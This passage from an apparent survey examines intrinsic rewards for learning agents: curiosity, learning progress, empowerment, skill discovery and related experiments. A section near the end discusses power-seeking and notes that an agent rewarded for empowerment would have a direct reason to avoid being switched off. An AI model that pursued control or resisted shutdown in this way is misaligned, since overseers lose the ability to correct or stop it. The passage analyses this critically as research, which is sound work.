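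The standard reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the unpredictability of the agent's states, from H[S|m], their unpredictability given the agent's model m. Evolution and experience have given people models in which they eat, drink and move about, so they would find being stuck in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might have different expectations.

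The reply answers the objection, but it depends mostly on the agent's expectations. An animal inherits its expectations, whereas a designer has to choose them for an artificial agent, which is much like choosing a reward. If the four-room robot expected a bare wall, the blank room would match its expectations perfectly. The information term also leads agents to leave dark rooms, but researchers included it for that purpose. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as explicitly constructed to produce information-seeking behaviour.

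### When every action teaches the same amount

The information term doesn't always work, either. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, studied linear-Gaussian systems, which engineers use widely. The system moves according to a fixed linear rule, an action usually adds a push, and both the motion and the sensor have bell-shaped noise of a fixed size. In the simplest case, with one position to track, the information gained from one observation is:

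information gain = ½ ln(1 + V/R)

V is the variance of the agent's prediction of its position, and R is the variance of the sensor noise. A push changes where the agent expects to be but does not change V or R, so every action has the same information gain. The agent therefore only steers towards its preferred observations.

The agent is right to be indifferent here. It already knows the rules, and its sensor works equally well everywhere, so no action would give it a better view. The result is more troubling for actions that switch the rule of motion, since these can change V. Koudahl and colleagues found that an agent maximising only the information term would explore in this case. But in the full formula, the varying part of the information term cancels against part of the preference term, so the agent doesn't explore.

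Corva restores the drive to explore by letting sensor noise depend on position, as it does for someone who has to walk closer to read a sign. In his example, V is 2 and the noise R is 1 + x², where x is the agent's expected position. Staying at 0 gives ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats of information, while moving to 2 raises R to 5 and gives 0.17, so the agent has a reason to stay where it can see well. His proof covers an agent that approximates its beliefs with a bell curve and takes the noise level from its predicted position. He leaves open whether a version of the effect holds for exact beliefs.

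### Too many possible futures

All of these objectives are hard to compute. Corva traces the problem to Alexander Feldbaum, a control theorist who pointed out that a controller has to steer a system and probe it at the same time. A method for finding the best balance exists, but the calculation is usually infeasible. An agent with 4 actions and 10 possible observations at each step has about 10³² possible histories after 20 steps. In small problems, such as two slot machines and ten pulls, the agent can group the many histories that lead to the same beliefs, but in general it has to approximate.

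The caterpillar's prior covers both worlds it might be in, but an agent in the real world can't store a complete description of even one possible world, and a faster computer wouldn't change that. Javed and Sutton's big-world hypothesis holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent can't learn one final solution and should keep adapting the best approximation it can store.

Researchers usually simulate a big world by limiting the agent's memory or computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the limit should come from the agent being part of the world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns on or off depending on its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so it could contain an agent made of finitely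 many cells, and it would be larger than any such agent.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let K(b) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence b. The sequence here is the agent's behaviour, meaning its observations and actions:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

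An agent that always presses the same button scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that presses buttons at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. An agent scores well only if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its experience. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this to the balance between novelty and learnability in definitions of open-endedness.

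No program can compute K in general, so they replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour and compares two versions of it. One stays frozen as it is now, and the other keeps learning:

estimated interactivity = sum of (frozen predictor's error² − learning predictor's error²)

The agent scores well by choosing behaviour that it can't yet predict but will soon learn to predict. If it stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero, so it always has an incentive to keep learning.

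The estimate is stricter than the definition in one useful way. Suppose an agent memorises 500 random presses, each a choice between two buttons, and repeats them forever. The definition gives it about 500 bits over 500 steps, because the sequence is complex and the agent's earlier presses reveal all of it. The estimate would give it zero once its predictor had learned the sequence.

In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A policy built from a deep linear network kept its interactivity high by producing waves that gradually changed shape. Adding layers raised interactivity a lot, but widening them helped only slightly. A standard nonlinear network failed, and its actions had no predictable pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues use this mainly to test whether a learning method can keep adapting. They speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity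 could learn any behaviour that needs no more than that, but they don't test this idea.

They also suggest using interactivity as an intrinsic reward in an external environment, though their experiment had none. There, the agent would need a model of its surroundings or some other way to estimate its score, but it would still not have to learn much about those surroundings. For example, a robot that could sense its own movements might score well in the blank room just by continually changing how it walked.

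## Can curiosity serve as the reward?

Curiosity rewards depend on how well an agent predicts what it observes, which gives it a reason to learn about its surroundings. By contrast, a robot that keeps changing how it walks learns to predict only its own behavior. Researchers have proposed many curiosity rewards since the early 1990s, often to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Rewarding mistakes

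In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model makes a wrong prediction. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the reward as the distance between the prediction and the result:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

The agent's model improves with practice, so its prediction error, which serves as the reward, falls in familiar places and the agent moves on to somewhere it understands less well. This works only where practice improves the predictions. If we measure the error in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw, the reward works like the entropy-seeking reward, and the four-room robot settles in front of the screen. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and a coin that the agent can keep flipping would trap it in the same way.

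In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to make the agent ignore randomness that has nothing to do with its actions. In their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, one network reduces each observation to a short list of features, φ. Another network compares the features before and after an action and has to work out which action the agent took. Training them together favours features that the agent's actions affect, and the reward is the error in predicting those features:

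reward = ‖predicted φ(next observation) − φ(next observation)‖²

The random images don't help identify the robot's actions, so the features can leave them out. But this fails when the agent's own actions produce the surprise. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) gives an example from a simulated building, where the agent sees only a cone in front of it. Every turn reveals things it couldn't have predicted. The features can't easily leave these out, because the network uses the changed view to identify a turn. The agent therefore turned more and moved forward less.

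### Rewarding novelty

Another approach is to reward something that has to fall with experience. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, a common bonus is:

reward = 1/√n(s)

The bonus for the fourth visit is half the bonus for the first, even if the agent has learned nothing. If each image, picture and door in the four-room building counts as one situation, and so does the blank wall, there are 1,049 situations, and 1,024 of them are on the screen. An agent that always goes where the bonus is highest tends to visit every situation about equally often, so it would spend about 98% of its time at the screen.

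Counting also breaks down with a real camera, which almost never records exactly the same image twice. Pseudo-counts deal with this by using a model that gives each image a probability. If training the model once more on an image makes that image much more probable, the image must have been unfamiliar. In the formula that Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give, PG is the rise in the logarithm of the probability:

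pseudo-count ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1)

For example, if training on an image once raises the model's probability for it from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. An image the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if the model treats it as similar to familiar ones, so the choice of model largely determines which images are treated as new.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler way to measure familiarity. They set up a network f with random internal numbers and never train it. It turns each observation x into a meaningless list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list:

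reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The prediction error is usually high for observations unlike those f̂ has trained on, and it falls as f̂ trains on similar ones. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good solution. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Their method avoids the second and third because f always produces the same output for the same observation and f̂ is large enough to reproduce f's outputs.

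This removes randomness from the question, but the observations can still be random. The robot's screen has only 1,024 images, so they would all become familiar eventually. A screen that showed new static at every step could keep producing unfamiliar inputs and hold the agent's attention much longer.

### Early results in games

Atari games became a standard test for curiosity rewards. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 games and reported faster learning than with occasional random actions. But on Q\*bert, the bonus lowered the score. The predictor adapted too slowly to an abrupt change in the game, so almost every situation earned the same bonus.

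The most famous test was the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to get past traps and find keys to explore a set of rooms. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues trained agents using only the random-network reward, not the game's score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run they found 21. They learned to collect keys because keys gave them access to new rooms.

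These agents did better when "game over" didn't cut off their expected future novelty. If dying ends that novelty, an agent has too much reason to avoid a risky jump that might lead to a new room. When Burda and colleagues added the game's score as a reward, their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. They believed it was the first to beat average human performance without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

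Taïga and colleagues got less encouraging results. They added several bonuses to the same strong learning algorithm, tuned each on Montezuma's Revenge and trained the agents for 200 million frames. The bonuses clearly beat occasional random actions on that game, and one based on pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points. On five other hard games they made no visible difference overall, and random actions did much better on Gravitar. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while the random-network and Pathak bonuses only matched random actions. Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games may have come from better learning algorithms.

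The comparison is somewhat unfair to the random-network method, because the agents trained for only a tenth as long and lacked other techniques critical to its earlier success. It is still good evidence that a bonus tuned on one hard game may not help on others.

### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber made a second proposal in 1991, which was to reward improvement:

reward = error before learning from an observation − error after learning from it

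An agent that can't learn anything from static gets no reward for watching it, no matter how surprising the static is. The table shows how each reward would affect the four-room robot.

| Reward | At the screen | At the button box | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 10 bits at every step, forever | 3 bits per untried button, then 0 | Stays at the screen |
| Visit counts | Falls slowly, over 1,024 images | Falls quickly, over 8 pictures | Nearly always at the screen |
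| Random network | Falls as the images become familiar | Falls as the pictures become familiar | Probably the screen for a long time |
| Learning progress | 0 once its estimate of the odds is accurate | 3 bits per untried button, then 0 | The button box, then no preference |

Learning progress gives the most sensible result, but it is hard to measure. For example, the robot might watch a fair coin and correctly expect heads half the time. If the coin lands heads and one training step raises the robot's estimate to 55%, its error on that flip falls from 1 bit to 0.86. The robot earns 0.14 bits for "progress" even though its prediction has become worse. If the next flip is tails, the estimate moves back and the robot earns another reward. A learner that keeps adjusting to each flip can therefore collect rewards from pure noise indefinitely.

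Averaging errors over many attempts measures progress more reliably but takes longer. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner divided a robot's situations into regions and tracked how quickly the error fell in each. For example, the error on an activity might fall by 0.01 per attempt, while chance typically shifts each measurement by 1. If the agent compares its last 43 attempts with the 43 before them, the average error should have fallen by 0.43, which is only twice as much as chance typically shifts the comparison. The agent needs 86 attempts at one activity to get even this much evidence of progress, and by then there may be little left to learn.

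### Telling progress from noise

Bhaskara and Wang's solution is to estimate how much error will remain when the model has finished learning:

reward = current error − predicted final error

A second network, the critic, learns to predict the world model's remaining error after each update. It is usually easier to learn how hard an outcome is to predict than to predict the outcome itself, and the critic can combine evidence from similar places. Its estimate should therefore become useful before the world model is accurate.

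The experiment used a 30 × 30 grid. In the learnable half, each cell has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| Random network that sees the pixels | 6.842 |
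| Visit counts | 5.588 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 |
| Random network that sees only the agent's position | 2.220 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 1.736 |

One-step learning progress did worse than no reward, as the coin example suggests. Random moves did well partly because the agent started next to the learnable half and had no walls in its way. Bhaskara and Wang expect random moves to do much worse in a maze.

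Avoiding the noisy cells explains only part of these results. Late in training, the agent rewarded based on visit counts spent 58.7% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for the agent that moved at random, yet its world model's error was more than twice as high. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent on noise, but the order of its visits probably mattered too. The world model trained on one observation at a time, so training on some cells may have worsened its predictions for others.

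Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network differently. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, it predicts the error that the previous version of the world model would have made:

reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Predicting the earlier error averages out some of the noise. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an idealised version of this reward is at least proportional to information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They describe the relationship as monotone, but their proof doesn't show that a more informative experience always earns a higher reward.

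The experiments tested the method on Mountain Car, with the usual rewards removed. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
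| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Pathak's method did very well until the agent could produce noise for itself. Learning Progress Monitoring was the most robust, though its results varied too much between runs to be sure that it beats disagreement among models. It also explored less than several rivals when there was no noise. In the noise-free version of a 3D maze, a rival covered slightly more ground according to the figures Hou and colleagues report, although they claim that Learning Progress Monitoring covered the most in every version. On Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring scored points within 20 million steps, while the random-network method needed 50 million.

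Blad and colleagues look at changes inside the model instead of its errors. For each observation, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how every internal number should change to reduce the error. A running average of recent gradients is called momentum. Random observations push the numbers in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel, whereas a real pattern keeps pushing in the same direction. The reward is high when an observation affects the numbers that are already changing consistently:

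reward = (1/√d) × Σ |gᵢ × mᵢ / sᵢ|

Here d is the count of internal numbers, gᵢ is the gradient for number i, mᵢ is its momentum, and sᵢ puts the numbers on a comparable scale.

In one test, an agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier should train on. The labels in one group were fully predictable, and those in the others were increasingly random. When rewarded for prediction error, the agent concentrated on the noisiest group. The momentum reward prevented this, and the agent chose all four groups about equally, but the classifier learned no faster than it did when the groups were chosen at random.

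The momentum reward was more useful in the simulated building. When Blad and colleagues used it in place of prediction error in Pathak's module, the agent could still reach the goal in the largest, six-room version. With the original reward, the module had lost almost all its advantage over an agent with no curiosity.

These results suggest that the noisy-TV problem is largely an estimation problem, and that better estimates can reduce it considerably. Most of the tests were small, though, and the added noise usually had no structure.

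### Progress beyond a plateau

An agent could measure its recent progress perfectly and still misjudge what it could learn in future. Suppose a short program generates the images on the robot's screen. The robot could predict every image if it worked out the program, but until then its error might stay at 10 bits. Its learning progress would then be zero, as it would be with a truly random screen, so it would have no reason to keep watching.

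Blad and colleagues point out that a model sometimes stops improving for a long time and then improves abruptly, and that its error can even rise before it falls. The critic in Curiosity-Critic would probably misjudge such a model, because it would learn to treat an error that isn't falling as permanent. Momentum might reveal changes that the error doesn't show, but Blad and colleagues leave testing this to later work.

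Schmidhuber later developed a broader version of learning progress, called compression progress. It counts the bits needed to describe the model as well as those needed to describe the data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model

The reward is the reduction in the total number of bits needed for the model and the data. Recording the pictures from 1,000 button presses takes 3,000 bits, at 3 bits each. The rule for the box takes only 24 bits and makes every picture predictable from the button, so discovering it saves 2,976 bits. Memorising random images from the screen saves nothing, because it only moves 10 bits per image from the data to the model.

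Like learning progress, this pays only after the agent has done the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether an agent can predict which data will reward further effort. They imagine a learner trying increasingly complex models of some data. If the last gain came at a complexity of m bits and the learner has now reached t bits, then:

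chance of any further gain ≈ 2^−(t − m)

This is accurate only up to a factor that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits without a gain make a further gain about a thousand times less likely. The result holds for random bits and for the output of a randomly chosen program. In both cases, how recently the last gain came matters far more than how large it was or how many came before it. Existing methods often use the size of recent progress instead.

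Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert between the formula's gap and ordinary time using the longest time that any program of a given length can run before stopping. This limit grows faster than any program can calculate, so an agent can't use the formula to decide how many hours to wait. They also ran every short program on three very simple kinds of computer, including 2.3 billion programs on one, for up to 100,000 steps each. In these runs too, the longer it had been since the last gain, the less compression remained to be found.

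This supports giving up on data that haven't yielded anything for a long time, but only for typical data, because some data have a long plateau followed by a large gain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect richly structured subjects, such as biology and the weather, to behave differently, because each discovery tends to reveal more to discover. For these subjects, a long history of progress may be a better guide to future progress than the most recent gain. The theory may therefore be least reliable in the environments best suited to an open-ended learner.

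### What is worth learning?

An agent rewarded only for curiosity can get through most of the first level of a hard game, and rewarding learning progress can keep it away from at least some kinds of noise. This makes curiosity a plausible reward for building a world model when there is no task. But, like information gain, it gives the agent no way to judge which parts of the world are worth modelling.

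If we put a box with a million buttons in the building, each with its own arbitrary picture, the robot could earn 3 bits from every button. A panel of eight switches that controlled the building's lights and doors might be worth only 24 bits in total. A reward for learning progress would give the robot no reason to try the panel first, and it could spend a million steps memorising pictures it would never need. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can't separate useful learning from memorisation either, and they think prediction-error curiosity has the same limit.

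The easiest new things for a curious agent to learn may require no skill. This problem is hard to see in Montezuma's Revenge because the game's designers put new rooms behind obstacles, so an agent looking for novelty has to learn to jump, avoid enemies and find keys.

Belikov thinks agents probably can't solve this kind of problem by themselves, because every reward based on information can leave them stuck on one absorbing activity. He suggests giving the environment limits, such as energy that runs out unless the agent finds somewhere to recharge. This would force the robot to leave the million buttons occasionally and learn where the charger is, but it could go straight back to the buttons once recharged.

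In the original building, the robot would learn what the eight buttons do and then have no reason to prefer any room. The hall gives it the widest choice of what to do next, but curiosity would never give it a reason to choose the hall, because it already knows where the 16 doors lead.

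## Can control over the future serve as the reward?

A designer who wants the robot to choose the hall could reward it for how much it can bring about from where it stands. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, describes empowerment as quantifying the options both available and visible to an organism. A lever therefore adds nothing to an agent's empowerment if the agent can never observe the lever's effect.

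### Counting what an agent can bring about

Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A, and then makes an observation, S. Its empowerment is:

empowerment = largest possible value of [H(S) − H(S|A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation, in bits, when the agent's actions are unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains when they are known. The difference, called mutual information, depends on how often the agent chooses each action sequence, so the definition uses the frequencies that make it largest.

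In a deterministic world, each sequence has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every result is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show. For one action in the four rooms, the calculation is:

| Room | H(S) | H(S\|A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
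| Blank room | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Screen room | 10 | 10 | 0 bits |
| Button room | At most 3 | 0 | At most 3 bits |
| Hall | 4 | 0 | 4 bits |

The button room reaches 3 bits only if all eight buttons bring up different pictures. With an arbitrary rule, they bring up about five different pictures on average, or 2.3 bits.

The screen is worth nothing because the robot's actions have no effect on its random images. Actions are also worth less when their effects are unreliable. If two buttons each bring up their own picture, the choice between them is worth 1 bit, but if the wrong picture appears on one press in ten, the choice is worth only 0.53 bits.

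Empowerment can also help with the box of a million buttons, which would keep a curious robot busy for a long time. If there are only eight pictures, the robot can choose which one the box ends up showing, so the box is worth 3 bits however many buttons it has. The panel of eight switches is worth 8 bits to a robot with eight steps, because it can leave the switches in any of 256 settings.

This advantage depends on counting only the final observation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts every distinguishable history instead. Eight steps are then worth 24 bits at the box and about 25 at the panel. If every button brought up a different picture, a single press would be worth 20 bits by either measure.

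### What it costs to calculate

A room's value also depends on how many steps ahead are counted. If the robot can walk from any room to the hall in one step and go through a door in the next, then with two steps every room is worth at least 4 bits, including the blank one. Counting very many steps can give all the rooms similar values, while counting only a few leaves out distant opportunities.

The computation needed to measure empowerment grows quickly with the horizon. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, so there are 3,125 sequences of five actions. On open floor these lead to only 61 squares, an empowerment of 5.9 bits, and from a corner they lead to 21, or 4.4 bits. With 15 actions there are about 30 billion sequences, and random sampling may miss the important ones. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT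 Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a bridge to a region full of options, which the agent can cross only if its first few actions are exactly right.

Noise makes the calculation harder because the program also has to find the best mix of sequences. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with every sequence equally likely. It measures how much each sequence's results differ from the average results, makes the more distinctive sequences more likely, and repeats. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot to run while moving and proposes a faster approximation.

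### Why it needs a model first

To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to know what its actions would do. Before the robot presses any buttons, it gives all eight pictures the same probability for every button. As far as it can tell, its choice of button makes no difference, so it estimates its empowerment there as zero. The estimate would rise as the robot learned the rule, but the robot has no reason to start learning it.

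Salge and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that empowerment is not designed for exploring, and they present it as a complement to curiosity.

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested the combination in a small grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent started in a corner and had to get past a narrow gap beside the lava. They ran each reward for 10,000 steps, five times:

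- **Information gain:** the agent discovered the most places but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava.
- **Empowerment:** the agent stayed where it started and never died.
- **The sum of the two:** the agent explored most of the world and discovered more places per death.

Empowerment probably did so badly partly because Mantiuk and colleagues calculated it only one step ahead. Their agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, so every clear patch of ordinary floor had the same empowerment, 1.58 bits. In a second experiment, an agent learned its own world model from images. With empowerment alone, it got around the first room but not through the gap, and adding information gain helped less than in the first experiment. Combining the two rewards is a sensible fix, but these experiments don't show how to weight them in a larger world.

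### Having control and using it

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do, whether or not it does any of it. The robot would go to the hall and might then stand there forever, because opening a door adds no reward unless there are more options on the other side.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. An agent seeking potential empowerment is like a hiker who climbs to a summit because many trails start there. Effective empowerment measures how much an agent's behaviour actually determines where it ends up. A hiker with high effective empowerment walks down a different trail each time.

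Skill discovery rewards the second kind. In the best-known method, Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), the agent receives a random skill number, z, at the start of each episode and acts on it throughout. A second network, q, sees the resulting situations, s, and tries to guess the number. The objective is:

I(S; Z) + H(A|S, Z)

The first term is the mutual information between situations and skills, so it favours skills that lead to recognisably different situations. The second favours varied actions within each skill. For the first term, the reward at each step is:

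reward = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the chance of drawing that number. The reward is zero when the network can only guess at random. With four skills, the robot could earn the maximum of 2 bits per step by going to a different room for each number. It would then have no reason to press a button or open a door. More skills would raise the maximum, but the robot could still reach it through trivial differences, as long as the network could recognise them.

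Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment equals the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting point. They also study whether empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks, which is the main question for a designer. In their setup, an agent learns skills without a reward, then receives a random reward and picks the best skill for it. If the world has a finite number of states, all equally likely to be rewarding, the average result is at least about half the skills' mutual information (measured in nats, with rewards on a suitable scale).

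This guarantee gives only a minimum. A place that leads reliably to two destinations can have higher empowerment than one that leads less reliably to three, even though the second is better when the reward could be at any of the three. The guarantee fails when rewards are concentrated on things that the agent's skills don't control, and in continuous worlds. For example, a robot that could put a pebble in any of a million distinguishable positions within a millimetre would have about 20 bits of control, but a reward that changed smoothly with position would be almost the same at all of them.

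### Rewarding variety itself

The maximum occupancy principle, developed by Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, rewards an agent for taking as many different paths through its possible actions and situations as it can. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) describes an objective that we can write as:

value = average of Σ γᵗ × [H(action | state) + β × H(next state | state, action)]

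The first term rewards varied actions, and the second rewards unpredictable results. Unlike mutual information, both terms add up from step to step, so an agent can calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it.

The objective can produce purposeful behaviour without rewarding any particular goal. An agent whose battery runs out can only stay still, which ends the variety in its behaviour, so it has a reason to recharge before then. It may even follow a completely predictable route to the charger because this allows more variety later.

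In the four rooms, the reward depends heavily on β. If β is 1, the screen adds 10 bits at every step, and the noisy-TV problem returns. If β is 0, only variety of action counts, so 16 levers that did nothing would be as good as the 16 doors. A negative β, which the review uses to approximate empowerment, penalises unpredictable results. It would keep the robot away from the screen, but it still wouldn't distinguish the doors from the useless levers.

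The same review arranges behaviour in a hierarchy:

- **Objective:** the single, permanent principle at the top, such as occupying as many paths as possible.
- **Motivation:** the intrinsic reward that expresses this objective as a number.
- **Drive:** a temporary need that serves the objective, such as thirst.
- **Goal:** a plan with an end point that satisfies a drive, such as walking to one of two wells.

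On this view, an animal drinks to keep moving, whereas in the usual account it explores to get water. The review argues that a permanent objective avoids an infinite regress, in which every goal needs a higher goal to explain it. But a permanent extrinsic reward as the highest goal would end the regress just as well.

Its better argument is that maximising a fixed extrinsic reward eventually leads to repetitive behaviour, whereas healthy animals keep varying what they do. This is suggestive, but Singh and colleagues' account, in which evolution builds in a reward for exploring, could also explain why animals vary their behaviour.

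### Comparing the rewards with real flies

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares an animal with agents that were each trained on one of 20 intrinsic rewards. The agents controlled a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body. Ten times per second, an agent chose among seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Every agent used the same network and trained for 50 million decisions.

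They then reproduced an earlier experiment in which nine flies walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. Activity in one region of the flies' brains had weakly predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds before it happened. Kutscher and colleagues tested how well they could predict each agent's turns equally far ahead from its internal activity, and from its movements alone. In the table, 50% is no better than guessing.

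| | Prediction from internal activity | Prediction from movement | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1,362 | 2,424 |
| Skill discovery (DIAYN) | 82.1% | 74.7% | 894 | 785 |
| Never Give Up, a novelty reward | 65.4% | 66.3% | 76 | 121 |
| Potential empowerment | 50.0% | 50.8% | 63 | 4,850 |
| One-step empowerment under the agent's own policy | 50.0% | 34.1% | 10,212 | 4 |

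Two other versions of empowerment did no better. One agent never turned, and the other turned only right, about 500 times a minute. DIAYN matched the flies best overall. Its two accuracies were in the same ratio as the flies', and its skills varied in left-right preference about as much as individual flies do. Two combinations of signals inside its network also tracked turning and walking speed much as the two sides of the flies' brain region do.

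The match is weaker evidence about planning than it first appears. Kutscher and colleagues pooled the turns of all nine flies, some of which nearly always turned the same way. Based on their published counts, always guessing each fly's more common direction would be right 61% of the time, so much of the 66.5% accuracy for flies could come from recognising the individual. The accuracy for DIAYN could likewise come from recognising the skill, because each test run used one skill for the full 30 minutes and the network received that skill's number as an input. The agent's raw body signals predicted its turns with 79.1% accuracy, almost as well as its internal activity did.

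These results fit Kutscher and colleagues' interpretation that the activity reflects a lasting style of exploring. A fixed skill isn't enough to match the flies, since an untrained DIAYN network and another skill-discovery method, tested the same way, didn't match them. But Kutscher and colleagues trained each method only once, and some of the flies' bias may come from how the experimenters mounted them on the ball.

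Even a perfect match would reveal little about general intelligence. It would suggest that a fly's wandering resembles the result of skill discovery, but other objectives might produce the same wandering. The experiment's designers supplied the seven behaviours, and they didn't test whether the agents could use their skills for a new task or keep acquiring more. Empowerment's poor score also doesn't show that it is a bad reward for an artificial agent, because an agent could be very unlike a fly and still be more capable.

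### Can power be an end in itself?

Researchers usually explain power-seeking as a means to an end. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, under certain symmetry assumptions, reward-maximising agents tend to prefer situations with many future options, because these are useful for many different rewards. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that an ideal agent would also seek power as a direct consequence of its objective.

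Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let π\* be the best policy and ζ the agent's prediction of what it will do. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, D(π\*, ζ), for the difference between the two. They then connect it with variational empowerment, an approximation that uses a second model to guess an agent's actions from their results:

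variational empowerment = mutual information − D(π\*, ζ)

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the penalty falls to zero. The paper concludes that the ideal agent maximises empowerment. The argument assumes that the agent gives the true world a nonzero probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can approximate empowerment. The paper reports no experiments.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a zero penalty makes the approximation exact without making the mutual information large. Suppose the four-room robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that it stays still in the blank room. The best policy is never to move. Once Self-AIXI predicts this perfectly, the penalty is zero. But its variational empowerment is also zero, because actions that never vary carry no information. In the hall, it could have had 4 bits.

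Hayashi and Takahashi's error comes from using one symbol for two different mixes of actions. They define empowerment using the most informative mix, but their derivation uses the actions of the policy that earns the most reward. Under the original definition, the mutual information depends on where the agent is, and their argument doesn't show that the agent would move to where it is higher.

They also show that, in the limit, the agent earns as much as AIXI, which maximizes only reward. They note that when the best policy always picks a single action, the penalty can have no effect on the agent's choices. Their example of intrinsic power-seeking is an agent that, given two regions with the same short-term reward, prefers the one where it has more control. They explain that this region may help the agent discover valuable strategies later. But AIXI already counts later rewards, so the agent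 is still seeking power as a means to reward.

The claim is true of a different agent, one whose reward is empowerment. This agent seeks control as an end because its designer rewarded control, so no theorem about AIXI is needed to show it. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the agent would also have a direct reason to avoid being switched off, even if staying on served no other purpose. How far it went in pursuing control would depend on how many steps ahead it looked and which options its world model included. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, the agent that looked one step ahead and knew only its starting corner never left that corner.

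## What should a world model be trained to predict?

To calculate its empowerment or plan ahead, an agent needs a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from its actions. Designers usually train the model to predict the next observation. This requires no task or labels, because the next observation itself shows how good the prediction was. But some parts of an observation matter far more than others for choosing actions, so a model can predict most of it accurately and still be useless for that purpose.

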